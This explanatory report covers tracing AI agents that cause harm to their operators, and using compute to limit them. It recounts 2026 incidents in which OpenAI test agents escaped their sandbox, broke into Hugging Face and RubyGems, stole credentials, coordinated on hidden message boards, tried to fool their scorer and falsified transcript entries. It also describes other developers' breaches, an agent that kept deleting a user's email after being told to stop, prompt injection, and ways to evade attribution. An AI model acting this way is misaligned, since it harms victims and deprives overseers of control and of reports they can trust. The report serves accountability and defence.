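# Tracing rogue AI agents to the responsible party, and limiting their access to data-centre compute

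## What does it mean to trace an agent's action, and why does compute matter?

An AI agent is a language model with a goal, a set of tools such as a web browser or a command line, and a loop that lets it take many steps without a human approving each one. The model only produces text. Software around it turns some of that text into actions, feeds the results back and prompts it for the next step. Tracing an agent means working backwards from one of those actions to the system behind it, the account or machines it ran on, and the person or company responsible for it. Every agent also runs on chips that somebody owns, many of them in data centres, so governments and companies can also restrict who gets this computing power ("compute") and what runs on it.

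The owner of a small online shop might find one morning that her site has slowed to a crawl. Her server log shows thousands of requests a minute, all looking up prices, from a handful of addresses that belong to a cloud firm. This could be an attack, or it could equally be someone's misconfigured price-monitoring agent, which is one of the cases *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses to set out the problem. Her log doesn't show which model produced the requests, which account paid for the model, or which company started the agent. She can block the addresses, but she doesn't know whom to ask to switch off whatever is sending the requests.

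Human intruders pose much the same problem, and Chocron and colleagues concede that agents are no more anonymous than people. Investigators can already solve single cases by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues worry about volume, since one operator can run many agents at once and each case needs its own investigation across several companies. Their evidence is indirect, consisting mostly of the growth in reported software vulnerabilities (up 263% between 2020 and 2025) and a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of enterprise applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026. Neither figure measures agent incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) describes a workshop where participants raised a second worry, which does not depend on volume. They pointed out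 that today's login and logging systems are built on the assumption that an identifiable human is behind each action.

### The parties, and what each of them sees

The shop owner is the victim, the party who suffers or observes the harm. To find out who is responsible, she may have to go through five other parties, though one company often has several of these roles.

| Party | Part in the chain | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
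|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model | Training data, test results, known weaknesses | How others use a model that runs on their machines |
| Model provider | Runs the model on its servers and answers calls to it | Text in and out, time, session, account | The agent's tools and its actions in the outside world |
| Operator | Sets the agent up and runs it | Goal, instructions, tools, the agent's own logs | Flaws that arose earlier, in training |
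| User | Gives tasks to an agent, often one that somebody else operates | Own requests and the results | The model, instructions and tools behind the results |
| Compute provider | Rents out machines | Customer account, payments, how busy the machines are, network traffic | Ordinarily, the programs and text inside a rented machine |
| Victim | Suffers or observes the harm | Requests, messages, network addresses, altered files | Model, session, account, operator |

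The most important evidence is split between the victim and the model provider. The shop owner has the requests the agent sent to the shop, but not the account behind them. A provider that keeps logs can record the account for each call, along with the input, the output, the time and the session (one continuous run of calls). But it sees only what passes between it and the operator's software. If that software summarises a web page before passing it to the model, the provider holds only the summary. It also can't directly see what the software did with the model's answer, so it has no record of the requests the shop received.

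The operator is better placed than either, at least in principle, because it chose the agent's goal and controls its tools. But it may know little about how the model fails. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a chain in which a developer trains the model, a second organisation adapts it, typically on cloud infrastructure, and a user puts it to work. It concludes that nobody in the chain has a complete picture. The people closest to the task understand what can go wrong in their own business but may not know about limitations that arose earlier in the chain.

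The term "provider" has different meanings in engineering and in EU law. Engineers use "model provider" for whoever hosts a model, who may not be its developer. Firms such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI, for example, serve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to paying customers. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" for the party that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and "deployer" for the party that uses a system under its authority. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) sorts AI incidents by those legal roles and counts a provider that tests its own system before release as the deployer too. Courts don't have to follow this research rule, but it fits the facts of many incidents in 2026.

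### Three things that "attribution" can mean

Technical attribution means identifying the model session or machine that produced an act. Organisational attribution means identifying the person or organisation behind it. Legal attribution means deciding who is legally responsible for the damage. Achieving one of these doesn't achieve the others, though people tend to speak of "tracing the agent" as if it did.

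A victim can have a detailed record of an attack and still lack even the technical link. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company reconstructed the timeline from more than 17,000 logged events, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that it did not know which model was behind the attack.

Even if a provider finds the session, it may not be able to identify the person responsible, because the account may belong to someone who signed up with a stolen card or to a firm that resells access to thousands of customers. Tracing is harder still when agents pass tasks to other agents. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), one agent hands a task to a second, which uses a third party's add-on to fetch sensitive data from an outside service. The log records the second agent's request but not that the first agent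 started the task, so an investigator can't use it to trace the request back to whoever gave the order.

Attribution to an organisation also comes in degrees. *Whose Risks Count?* distinguishes between parties that the material names, parties it describes without naming ("a US regional bank") and parties it identifies only by category ("scammers"). Anything less than a name is of little use to someone seeking compensation, but a description may be enough for a regulator who can demand the missing details.

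Legal attribution can fail even when the company behind an agent is publicly known. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, argues that American consumer-protection law covers what a company's agents do, but that criminal hacking law may not be so broad. A company could then be liable for an intrusion under one statute but not under another, on the same technical evidence. A company can also be identified before the technical tracing is done, if it comes forward before anyone outside has matched any sessions.

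### Four situations

How hard each kind of attribution is depends on who runs the agent and where. Four situations cover most of the ground.

(a) A developer's own agent escapes a test or exceeds its task. The developer is also the model provider and operator, so one company holds the session logs, the instructions and often the machines. Tracing the agent should be easy for that company, provided that somebody looks, but it is close to impossible for outsiders until the company discloses what happened. Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026) lists several such incidents: break-ins by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and government sites, by Anthropic's Claude at four companies, and by Google's Gemini at three companies during cybersecurity experiments. Identity checks on cloud customers do little against an agent that runs on its developer's own cluster.

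(b) A customer's agent is misconfigured or hijacked. The operator meant no harm and has no reason to hide. Chocron and colleagues imagine a customer-retention agent that finds that messages that make customers feel guilty reduce cancellations, and escalates to harassment. They also describe a browsing agent that reads an instruction planted on a web page and starts sending data out, an attack called prompt injection. Sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), though that figure dates from late 2025 and had been falling. Hijacking also adds a party to the legal question, since whoever planted the text is neither operator nor user.

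(c) A customer uses an agent maliciously. In this case the operator may give a false name, spread the work over several accounts, or put software between the agent and the model that rewrites incoming text to remove anything traceable. Capable criminals still rent their models, however, which helps investigators. Chocron and colleagues cite two examples. A suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. In both cases the model calls passed through a company that ties calls to accounts.

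(d) A copy of a model runs on rented, stolen or privately owned machines, outside any model provider's logs. The model may be open-weight, or somebody may have stolen its parameters. Chocron and colleagues exclude this situation from their tracing method, so an operator can escape the method by running a model this way. Doing so now means giving up less capability. In late 2025 Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and noted that anyone can run and modify them without the original developer's oversight. Hugging Face lawfully ran a model this way during its own investigation. Commercial models refused to process the attack logs, so its staff ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own infrastructure, and the data stayed there. If an attacker does the same, no model provider has a session to search, and the remaining evidence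 is with the victim, with whoever owns or rents out the machines, and on the machines themselves.

An agent can move from one situation to another. One that began in a developer's test and copied its own parameters to an outside server would start in (a) and end in (d). An open-weight model running on a commercial host belongs in (b) or (c), because the host can log the calls.

### Why every agent needs chips

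A trained model is a file of numbers, called parameters, and it runs only when a chip multiplies them with some input. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, needs 200 gigabytes of memory just to load, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Smaller models fit on smaller machines, but the strongest ones need specialised chips, and those chips have an owner, a location and an electricity bill. Compute matters because an agent cannot keep running once its chips are stopped, whatever it does to its logs or its name.

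The loop that drives the agent, by contrast, needs little compute and can run almost anywhere. In (b) and (c) it normally runs separately from the model. The addresses in the shop owner's log therefore probably lead to a cheap rented server that runs the loop, while the model runs in another company's data centre. Shutting down that server stops the traffic for the moment, but the operator can still start the same loop elsewhere with the same model account.

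Renting compute can mean two things. A customer can rent machines by the hour from a cloud firm, known as a compute provider, and run any model on them. The compute provider sees little of the content and keeps mainly billing and usage records. Alternatively, a customer can pay a model provider for answers from a model it hosts, with the price based on the amount of text. The model provider then has logs of the customer's sessions.

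It also matters what the chips are doing. Training sets the parameters: the developer passes enormous quantities of text through the model and adjusts the numbers after each batch, typically on thousands of linked chips over weeks or months. Inference is running the model once training has finished. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of one, and inference takes about two. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens then costs

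6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

while an agent that processes a million tokens in the course of a job costs

2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁶ = 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The training run equals thirty million such jobs. These figures are rough and ignore techniques that reduce the compute needed for both, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. A rule that applies only above some very large amount of training compute will cover the training of a frontier model but miss a single stolen copy being run. However, anyone running a rogue copy needs continued access to chips, because the agent requires more inference for each further step.

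The two overlap in reinforcement learning, where developers have a model attempt tasks, often with real tools, and adjust its parameters according to the results. The model therefore acts as an agent during training, inside the developer's own cluster, before its release.

An agent can also misuse compute itself. Fortune (2026) reported in March that a Chinese agent had secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, which it could do without a rental contract.

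### The dispute over "rogue"

"Rogue" had a stronger sense before these incidents. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio was concerned with AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. He wrote that a few people with genocidal aims could build such a system on purpose, or developers could build one unwittingly because its goals do not match what they intended. Fortune applied the same term to much smaller events. Besides the cryptocurrency case, it cited an agent that published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, and another that kept deleting the email of Summer Yue, who works on agent safety at Meta, after she had repeatedly told it to stop. Fortune argued that three such cases in three weeks meant rogue AI was no longer hypothetical.

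Critics object that calling an agent "rogue" deflects blame from companies. In TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026), Bernard Montel of Tenable argues that an agent which behaves unpredictably is nearly always doing what its developers optimised it to do, by a shortcut they failed to anticipate. (Tenable sells security products, so he has an interest in recommending technical controls, but the argument does not depend on who makes it.) The technology-law scholar writing in Homeland Security News Wire similarly argues that headlines suggest the companies could have done little. Anika Collier Navaroli, in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, cites an Associated Press warning to journalists that AI systems do not think, feel, want or understand. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, rejects talk of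 agents that "break loose". According to CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*, he said that reviews of audit trails had shown the systems carrying out their instructions.

OpenAI itself, however, called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* examines how far the incidents support that description. It also reports that outside investigators found that agents meant to work separately had opened a channel to each other, divided up the work and, in some cases, tried to interfere with their own scoring.

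Much of this disagreement is about what counts as an instruction. OpenAI gave its agents the goal, and in that sense Ferguson is right. But according to the investigators, the agents pursued it by means the evaluators had not intended, which "it did what it was told" leaves out. Neither description relieves the company of responsibility, so the critics' main point holds even if one keeps the word "rogue".

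For tracing, "rogue" works best as a descriptive term that implies neither intent nor malice. A rogue agent is one that acts outside what its operator authorised, whatever the cause. A rogue deployment is a running copy of a model that the party entitled to control it has not authorised or no longer controls. The agent that emptied Yue's inbox was rogue in the first sense, which doesn't require anyone to have stolen or copied a model. A stolen model running on a rented server is a rogue deployment even if it only writes harmless poetry. Both definitions depend on a record of what somebody authorised, and when a developer's own test goes wrong, the company whose agent did the damage holds that record.

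## How were the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 traced to their source?

In most of the cases that became public in 2026, the agents belonged to a developer that already held the records. The cases differ mainly in who started investigating and when. Hugging Face investigated the largest intrusion for a week before anyone at OpenAI made the connection. In two other cases, outsiders identified the source months after the event from what the agents had left on public websites.

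### The Hugging Face intrusion

In early July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit flaws in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells to customers, and the other was a research model it did not intend to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards and relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet.

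According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents escaped on 8 July. They found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, used these and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 production servers. They took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The announcement blamed an autonomous agent system, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026), but Hugging Face could not name the model. The timeline it later rebuilt from its logs starts at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, two days before the agents entered production systems, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face could therefore trace the agents'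 actions almost minute by minute, but still did not know which company was responsible for them.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. By then agents were also attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the alert concerned those attacks. Staff saw no link to Hugging Face.

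OpenAI found the link to the July attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, while responding to the alert. The agents had been storing files in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and the files that responders preserved from this account included Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, so both companies had identified the same stolen credentials. Hugging Face also reported that, in its own investigation, it had found the network name of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account.

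The credentials alone would have left some doubt, since the agents had found many of them on public pages where another attacker could have found them too. OpenAI writes only that the match made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The server name and the shared storage account are much harder to explain as coincidence, but Hugging Face already had both in its own evidence and could not make sense of them until OpenAI called.

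OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July. Attribution took nine days from 11 July and one day from the alert.

### The signals OpenAI missed

Nine days seems less quick given what OpenAI's staff had seen before the attack. In late May an internal team observed an agent posting on an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a shared store of software packages to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had knocked the package store offline, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it down, revoked the credentials and blocked the paths the agents had used. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and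 the agents escaped again the next day.

The technical attribution worked in June. Responders matched the suspicious traffic to the right evaluation two weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face, but judged it harmless enough to continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time. Axios reported these signals in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Better tracing tools would have changed little here, because the company already knew whose agents they were.

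The public learned the details slowly, and first from the victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) published a short statement on 21 July and promised a technical report. About a week later, Hugging Face released a full timeline. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called it "extremely detailed" and noted that OpenAI had yet to explain how the agents had escaped. Forlini (2026) also contrasted the two companies' disclosures in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Its 37-page report and a 91-page outside analysis came out on 26 August (Fortune, 2026).

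### How outside investigators reconstructed 1,200 agents

The outside analysis came from two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 worth.

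OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all supposed to work in isolation, and nobody knew at first which ones had taken part in the attack. So the investigators began with the message board. On 20 July, OpenAI had copied the relevant part of the package store, about 20 million files and folders. The agents consistently began their messages with "zz", apparently because the store listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, and filtering for that prefix left 1.2 million entries. The vast majority were fragments of larger files. After piecing these together, the investigators had about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, plus a few thousand more that they could not classify.

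The messages showed only what agents told each other, so the investigators also needed transcripts, which record everything an agent wrote and did during one run, including its written reasoning. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Because of how it was chosen, this set was of little use for estimating how many agents used the board without joining the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI instead supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's location. There were 1,196 of these, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Allowing for overlap with the earlier set, the investigators had around 1,300 transcripts in total.

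The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of a run but none for the steps in between. Wijk and colleagues estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved for them. They could then match a message to the agent that wrote it and to the agents that later read it, and follow a stolen credential or a plan from one run to the next.

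To test for gaps, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent action that produced each one. From this they estimate that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. Many transcripts were incomplete, so they could read only a bit over 90% of it.

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible because the given vulnerability can't be exploited, and agents stuck with such a task looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Judging by their written reasoning, most broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. One agent had opened the board, and another coordinated much of the research into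 cheating and issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Hundreds of sessions contributed to the intrusion, so it could not be traced to a single one.

The agents had also tampered with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, roughly 7%, contain falsified entries that show one command when the machine ran another. All the falsifications that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and in their reasoning the agents discussed deceiving the scorer and did not mention human investigators. The investigators could not rule out subtler cases. The copy of the message board may also have been altered, because OpenAI made it on 20 July and agents had gained enough control by 19 July to edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents edited or deleted many.

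Another weakness is that the investigators could not read most of the material themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they delegated much of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third summarised a plainly malicious act without clearly saying so. The number of agents on the board is probably the most reliable finding, because it rests on a text search and a random check. The account of motives depends far more on what the AI analysts selected.

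OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It defined the period as 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It excluded the incidents of May, the attack on its own systems and the quality of its internal investigation. The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, though they state that, apart from what they note, it withheld nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, they considered that a harsh report might deter other companies from inviting outside investigators. The Decoder reports that the full investigation METR would want includes tracing the misbehaviour to particular training runs and could take weeks or months.

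### A German wiki and a flood of Ruby packages

Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the AI researcher Cormac Slade Byrd told Reuters that they spent part of August searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Late that month they found DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that people had edited only 20 times in ten years. By then it held thousands of posts by AI agents, which had been using it to share answers on a timed research task. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet.

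*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* bases its attribution on several clues, none of which would be enough alone. Agents signed with names such as "OpenAIResearcher", which anyone could have typed. Of about 17,000 edits, 98.5% came from addresses in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI and many other companies use. A more specific clue is that minutes after an edit, the same page usually received a visit from addresses that OpenAI publishes for ChatGPT's page-fetching tool. This points to OpenAI's models but doesn't show whether a customer was running them.

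The researchers argued that the agents were OpenAI's own, partly because of the scale of the activity. They counted over 3,700 self-chosen agent names in six weeks, and a project of that size would have been expensive for an outsider. They also found that visitors from 13 internet addresses registered to OpenAI began browsing the wiki on 21 June, in a pattern that looked human. The agents stopped posting the next day, apart from a few edits in early July. OpenAI has since confirmed that the agents were its own.

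If those visitors were OpenAI staff, the company had traced the agents by 21 June, four weeks after their first post on the wiki. But Helmut Leitner, who hosts the site, told Reuters in September that OpenAI had not contacted him. The wiki's operator had meanwhile spent hours cleaning up. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the episode was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on the Hugging Face incident. That is a fair reason for leaving it out of the report, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't contact Leitner.

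The wiki then helped to solve an older case. On 11 and 12 May, newly created accounts uploaded more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, the main public registry of code packages for the Ruby programming language. Its maintainers closed registration for four days and removed over 500 packages as malicious. Security firms began investigating at once, and one of them, Socket, named the campaign GemStuffer. The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026) reported on 13 May that the packages mostly collected pages from the websites of British local councils. Those pages are public, and nobody could see why an attacker would go to such trouble to collect them.

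The question stayed open for four months. After the wiki report came out, volunteers looked for other places the same agents might have used. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, first noticed that they had probably uploaded to RubyGems. On 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) published the case for this in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, using only packages that anyone could download.

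Some of their evidence is stronger than the rest. An AI-text detector rated the packages it checked as machine-written, which at most shows that some language model wrote them. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names and fifteen gave it as their author, but someone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI could have added that. The overlap with the wiki is better evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the two groups of agents accessed 49 of the same files, and that 1,397 packages mention a web-reading service which the wiki agents used heavily. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, also finds this the most convincing evidence. The timing strengthens it, since the flood of packages came before the first posts on DSEWiki, when nobody could have seen the wiki agents' habits there and copied them.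 RubyGems was more cautious and stressed that its own data could not prove that AI agents had made the packages, according to Dünya's *OpenAI ajanları sınırı aştı 500’den fazla zararlı paket kaldırıldı*.

OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own, saying they had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". La Opinión's *OpenAI suma otro incidente de seguridad tras el ataque de sus agentes* (2026) adds that this happened during a training run and that OpenAI was still reviewing the incident with RubyGems. Kitts and colleagues found that some of the agents had also tried to steal other users' access keys, so "benign" is a poor description of what those agents did, though it may well describe their tasks. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* reports that RubyGems told the researchers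 it had found no evidence that anyone had stolen keys this way.

Before September, OpenAI had never told the registry that it was responsible, as far as the researchers could learn from people in the RubyGems community. Willison thinks either OpenAI could not find the episode in its logs, even after the Hugging Face and wiki cases, or it knew and kept quiet. It is also possible that one team knew agents had reached the registry but nobody connected this with the flood. OpenAI's August report describes what individual agents did on 8, 12 and 13 May, in some cases down to the text of a note, so at least some logs from that week had survived. This makes it less plausible that OpenAI was simply unable to find the episode.

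### When the developer comes forward first

Other developers disclosed incidents that no victim had publicly linked to them. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, both Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Anthropic's first disclosure, on 30 July, covered break-ins at three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models had also published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September. Google belongs in the same group because of Gemini's three break-ins.

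The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the Hugging Face case prompted other developers to search their own records. If so, developers could trace such acts from stored transcripts months later, but hadn't checked before. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into in April may have waited until late July for an explanation, unless Anthropic warned them privately.

Tracing an incident to its source can be harder when the developer hired an outside firm to set up the cyber test, because each holds different records. The contractor knows which addresses it meant the agent to reach, and the developer has the model's transcripts. If the agent attacks a real company, it may have broken through a barrier, or there may have been no barrier because the test network was misconfigured. Telling which happened requires both sets of records.

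The Australian government also learned late of the incident at its Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system. The incident took place on 18 June, and the government found out on 10 September, 84 days later.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025, by contrast, the model provider noticed first, and the agents' operator was a customer with good reason to hide. Anthropic's own report says that it detected suspicious use of Claude Code in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, informed affected organisations and brought in the authorities. No victim had to supply a matching credential, because Anthropic knew which account was behind each command.

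Identifying the people behind the accounts was harder. Anthropic stated with high confidence that the operator was a Chinese state-sponsored group, but it published little on how it had reached that conclusion. It may have had good grounds, since a provider can see payment details, network addresses, working hours and choice of targets, and can compare them with what governments and security firms know about existing groups. It may also have good reasons to keep such evidence secret, since the group could learn from it what to change. Still, outsiders have to take the finding on trust, whereas anyone can download the data behind the wiki report and check its argument.

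OpenAI confirmed that the agents in the Hugging Face, wiki and RubyGems cases were its own, so the researchers' evidence was never tested against a denial. A state running an espionage campaign won't confirm that an agent is its own, and neither will most criminals. The success of outside researchers in September is therefore weak evidence of how well they would do against an operator who disputes their findings.

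### How long it took

Days in the table run from the first act against the victim, except in the espionage case, where they run from the day Anthropic noticed the activity.

| Case | Count starts | Days to attribution | Days until the victim was told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 9 | 9 |
| DSEWiki | 24 May 2026 | about 100 for outsiders; 28 or fewer for OpenAI, judging by the visits from its addresses | Host still not contacted when Reuters asked in September |
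| RubyGems | 11 May 2026 | 123 | 123 or more, going by the researchers' account |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 84 at most | 84 |
| Espionage through Claude Code | mid-September 2025 | about 10 for the accounts; about 60 until Anthropic publicly named a state | During the ten-day investigation |

Anthropic's three break-ins were disclosed on 30 July, between 91 and 120 days after the earliest test in April.

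Technical difficulty explains little of the variation in these delays. The Hugging Face intrusion was by far the most complicated in the group, yet it had the shortest delay of the 2026 cases. Hugging Face's security team noticed it within days, OpenAI's staff read the public announcement, and a second alert at OpenAI happened to come the same week. The wiki, by contrast, had a host and an operator who deleted pages by hand.

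### Cases that never reach the table

These delays also come only from solved cases. An untraced incident from May 2026 isn't in the table, and if someone traces it in December, it will be added with a delay of about 200 days. A table made at the end of July would have included Hugging Face, at nine days, but not the wiki or RubyGems. The typical delay will therefore probably grow as researchers work through the backlog, even if companies get faster.

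Tracing also depends on what websites keep. DSEWiki saves every edit of more than 64 characters, and another wiki that the agents used saves those of more than 100, so part of the conversation is permanently lost. Volunteers could search the saved edits because both wikis are public. If an agent had misused a private database or a web form, only the owner's or developer's logs would contain a trace.

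OpenAI is prominent in the record at least partly because its agents put the company's name into their usernames and packages. Once volunteers knew that, they could search for the name. Agents from other developers may behave the same way without naming their developer. Wijk and colleagues mention that improvised message boards have also turned up in incidents with other companies' agents. The known cases are therefore not enough to determine which developer's agents break out most often.

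New sites kept turning up through early September. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding one after another, and Fortune (2026) reported several more that the Nightingale group had identified. Reuters counted at least ten beyond the original wiki and quoted one of the researchers as saying, "We have no idea how much is out there."

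The largest gap in tracing is for agents that no AI developer is running. In every 2026 case in the table whose source is public, a developer was running the agents and could check its logs to confirm the finding. If an open-weight model on a rented server had flooded RubyGems in May, researchers could have studied the same packages and perhaps concluded that a language model wrote them, but they could not have asked OpenAI or any other developer to confirm the source from its logs. For four months, security firms had GemStuffer on file as a strange malware campaign with no clear purpose, and some of the other unexplained campaigns in their files may also be the work of agents.

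## How can a harmful act be matched to a model session and an account?

If no developer comes forward, an investigator has to start from the victim's records. The shop owner has a list of IP addresses belonging to a cloud firm. The firm can look up which customer was using an address at that minute and how the customer paid. If it also preserves a copy of the rented server, the investigator may find the agent's software there, and the key the software uses to log in to a model provider. The provider can match the key to an account, which has its own payment details and login history.

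This route works, but slowly. Few companies will give customer data to a stranger, so most steps require a court order or something similar, and a request to a company abroad can take months. Sometimes a mistake by the attacker makes much of this unnecessary. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, cite a case where an intruder left session logs and configuration files exposed, and the security firm Palo Alto Networks learned from them that the intruder was using a DeepSeek model and which software was driving it.

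Chocron and colleagues propose a protocol meant to skip most of the chain by giving the model provider something it can search for. The provider can tie a session to an account, but if it only has a report that an agent overloaded a shop's website, it can't tell which of many thousands of sessions to look at.

### Planting a signal for the agent to carry

A canary is a distinctive signal placed in content that the agent will read. When the agent passes this content to its model, the provider's log records the signal alongside the account. The protocol has four steps.

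1. An authorised party, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, takes the victim's report and works out what the agent reads. It draws up a list of possible canaries that suit this kind of content, picks some at random, keeps the choice secret and works them into something the agent is about to read.
2. It records when the agent reads the content and allows a margin on either side, since calls can wait in a queue and clocks can disagree.
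3. It sends the chosen canaries, the time window and a matching threshold to each participating provider.
4. The provider scores every session that was active in the window and ranks those that reach the threshold. It can then warn, slow down or suspend the account itself, or pass the result on for legal process.

The difficulty of the first step depends on the agent. A scam agent that chats with its victims reads whatever they reply, so the authorised party can take over one of the conversations and choose when to send the canary. An agent that decides where to go next is harder to reach, because someone has to guess its route and plant canaries ahead of it. The shop owner's visitor keeps returning to the same price pages, so a made-up product code on one of them would serve as a canary, with an alert that fires when the page is fetched. An agent that works through a company's staff list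 is also fairly predictable, but one that merely favours a certain type of company may never come across the canary. The search then finds nothing, but the wrong guess doesn't incriminate anyone else.

A product code of this kind is a lexical canary, an exact string that the provider finds by text search. Any string works if it is long enough to be unique within the time window, so the victim's records may already contain one, such as an unusual filename that only this server sent out. Planting a new canary requires the agent to be still active, but a string that the agent read during the attack can identify its session after it has stopped, as long as the provider still has the log.

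However, exact strings are easily altered or lost. A phone agent's speech recognition may transcribe a reference number incorrectly, a browsing agent may summarise a page before the model sees it, and a long-running agent may condense its earlier messages. These changes happen without any intent to hide, but an operator who does want to hide something can have software rewrite all incoming text.

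Chocron and colleagues therefore also use semantic canaries, which are meanings, styles, functions or structures that don't depend on particular words. Examples include an angry caller, who remains angry when the text is paraphrased, and a web page organised like a library catalogue. To find semantic canaries, the provider runs a classifier over either the session's text or the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text.

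Many callers are angry, so a single property like anger doesn't identify anyone. The authorised party therefore plants k such properties, and a session matches if the provider finds at least m of them in it.

### How many sessions match by chance

An invented example shows what the combination achieves. Suppose that each property occurs naturally in 10% of sessions, that the properties are independent of each other, and that 100,000 sessions are active in the window. With five planted properties and a threshold of four, the probability that an unrelated session matches is

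5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00046,

which gives about 46 chance matches. With nine planted properties and a threshold of eight, it is

9 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9 + 0.1⁹ = 0.000000082,

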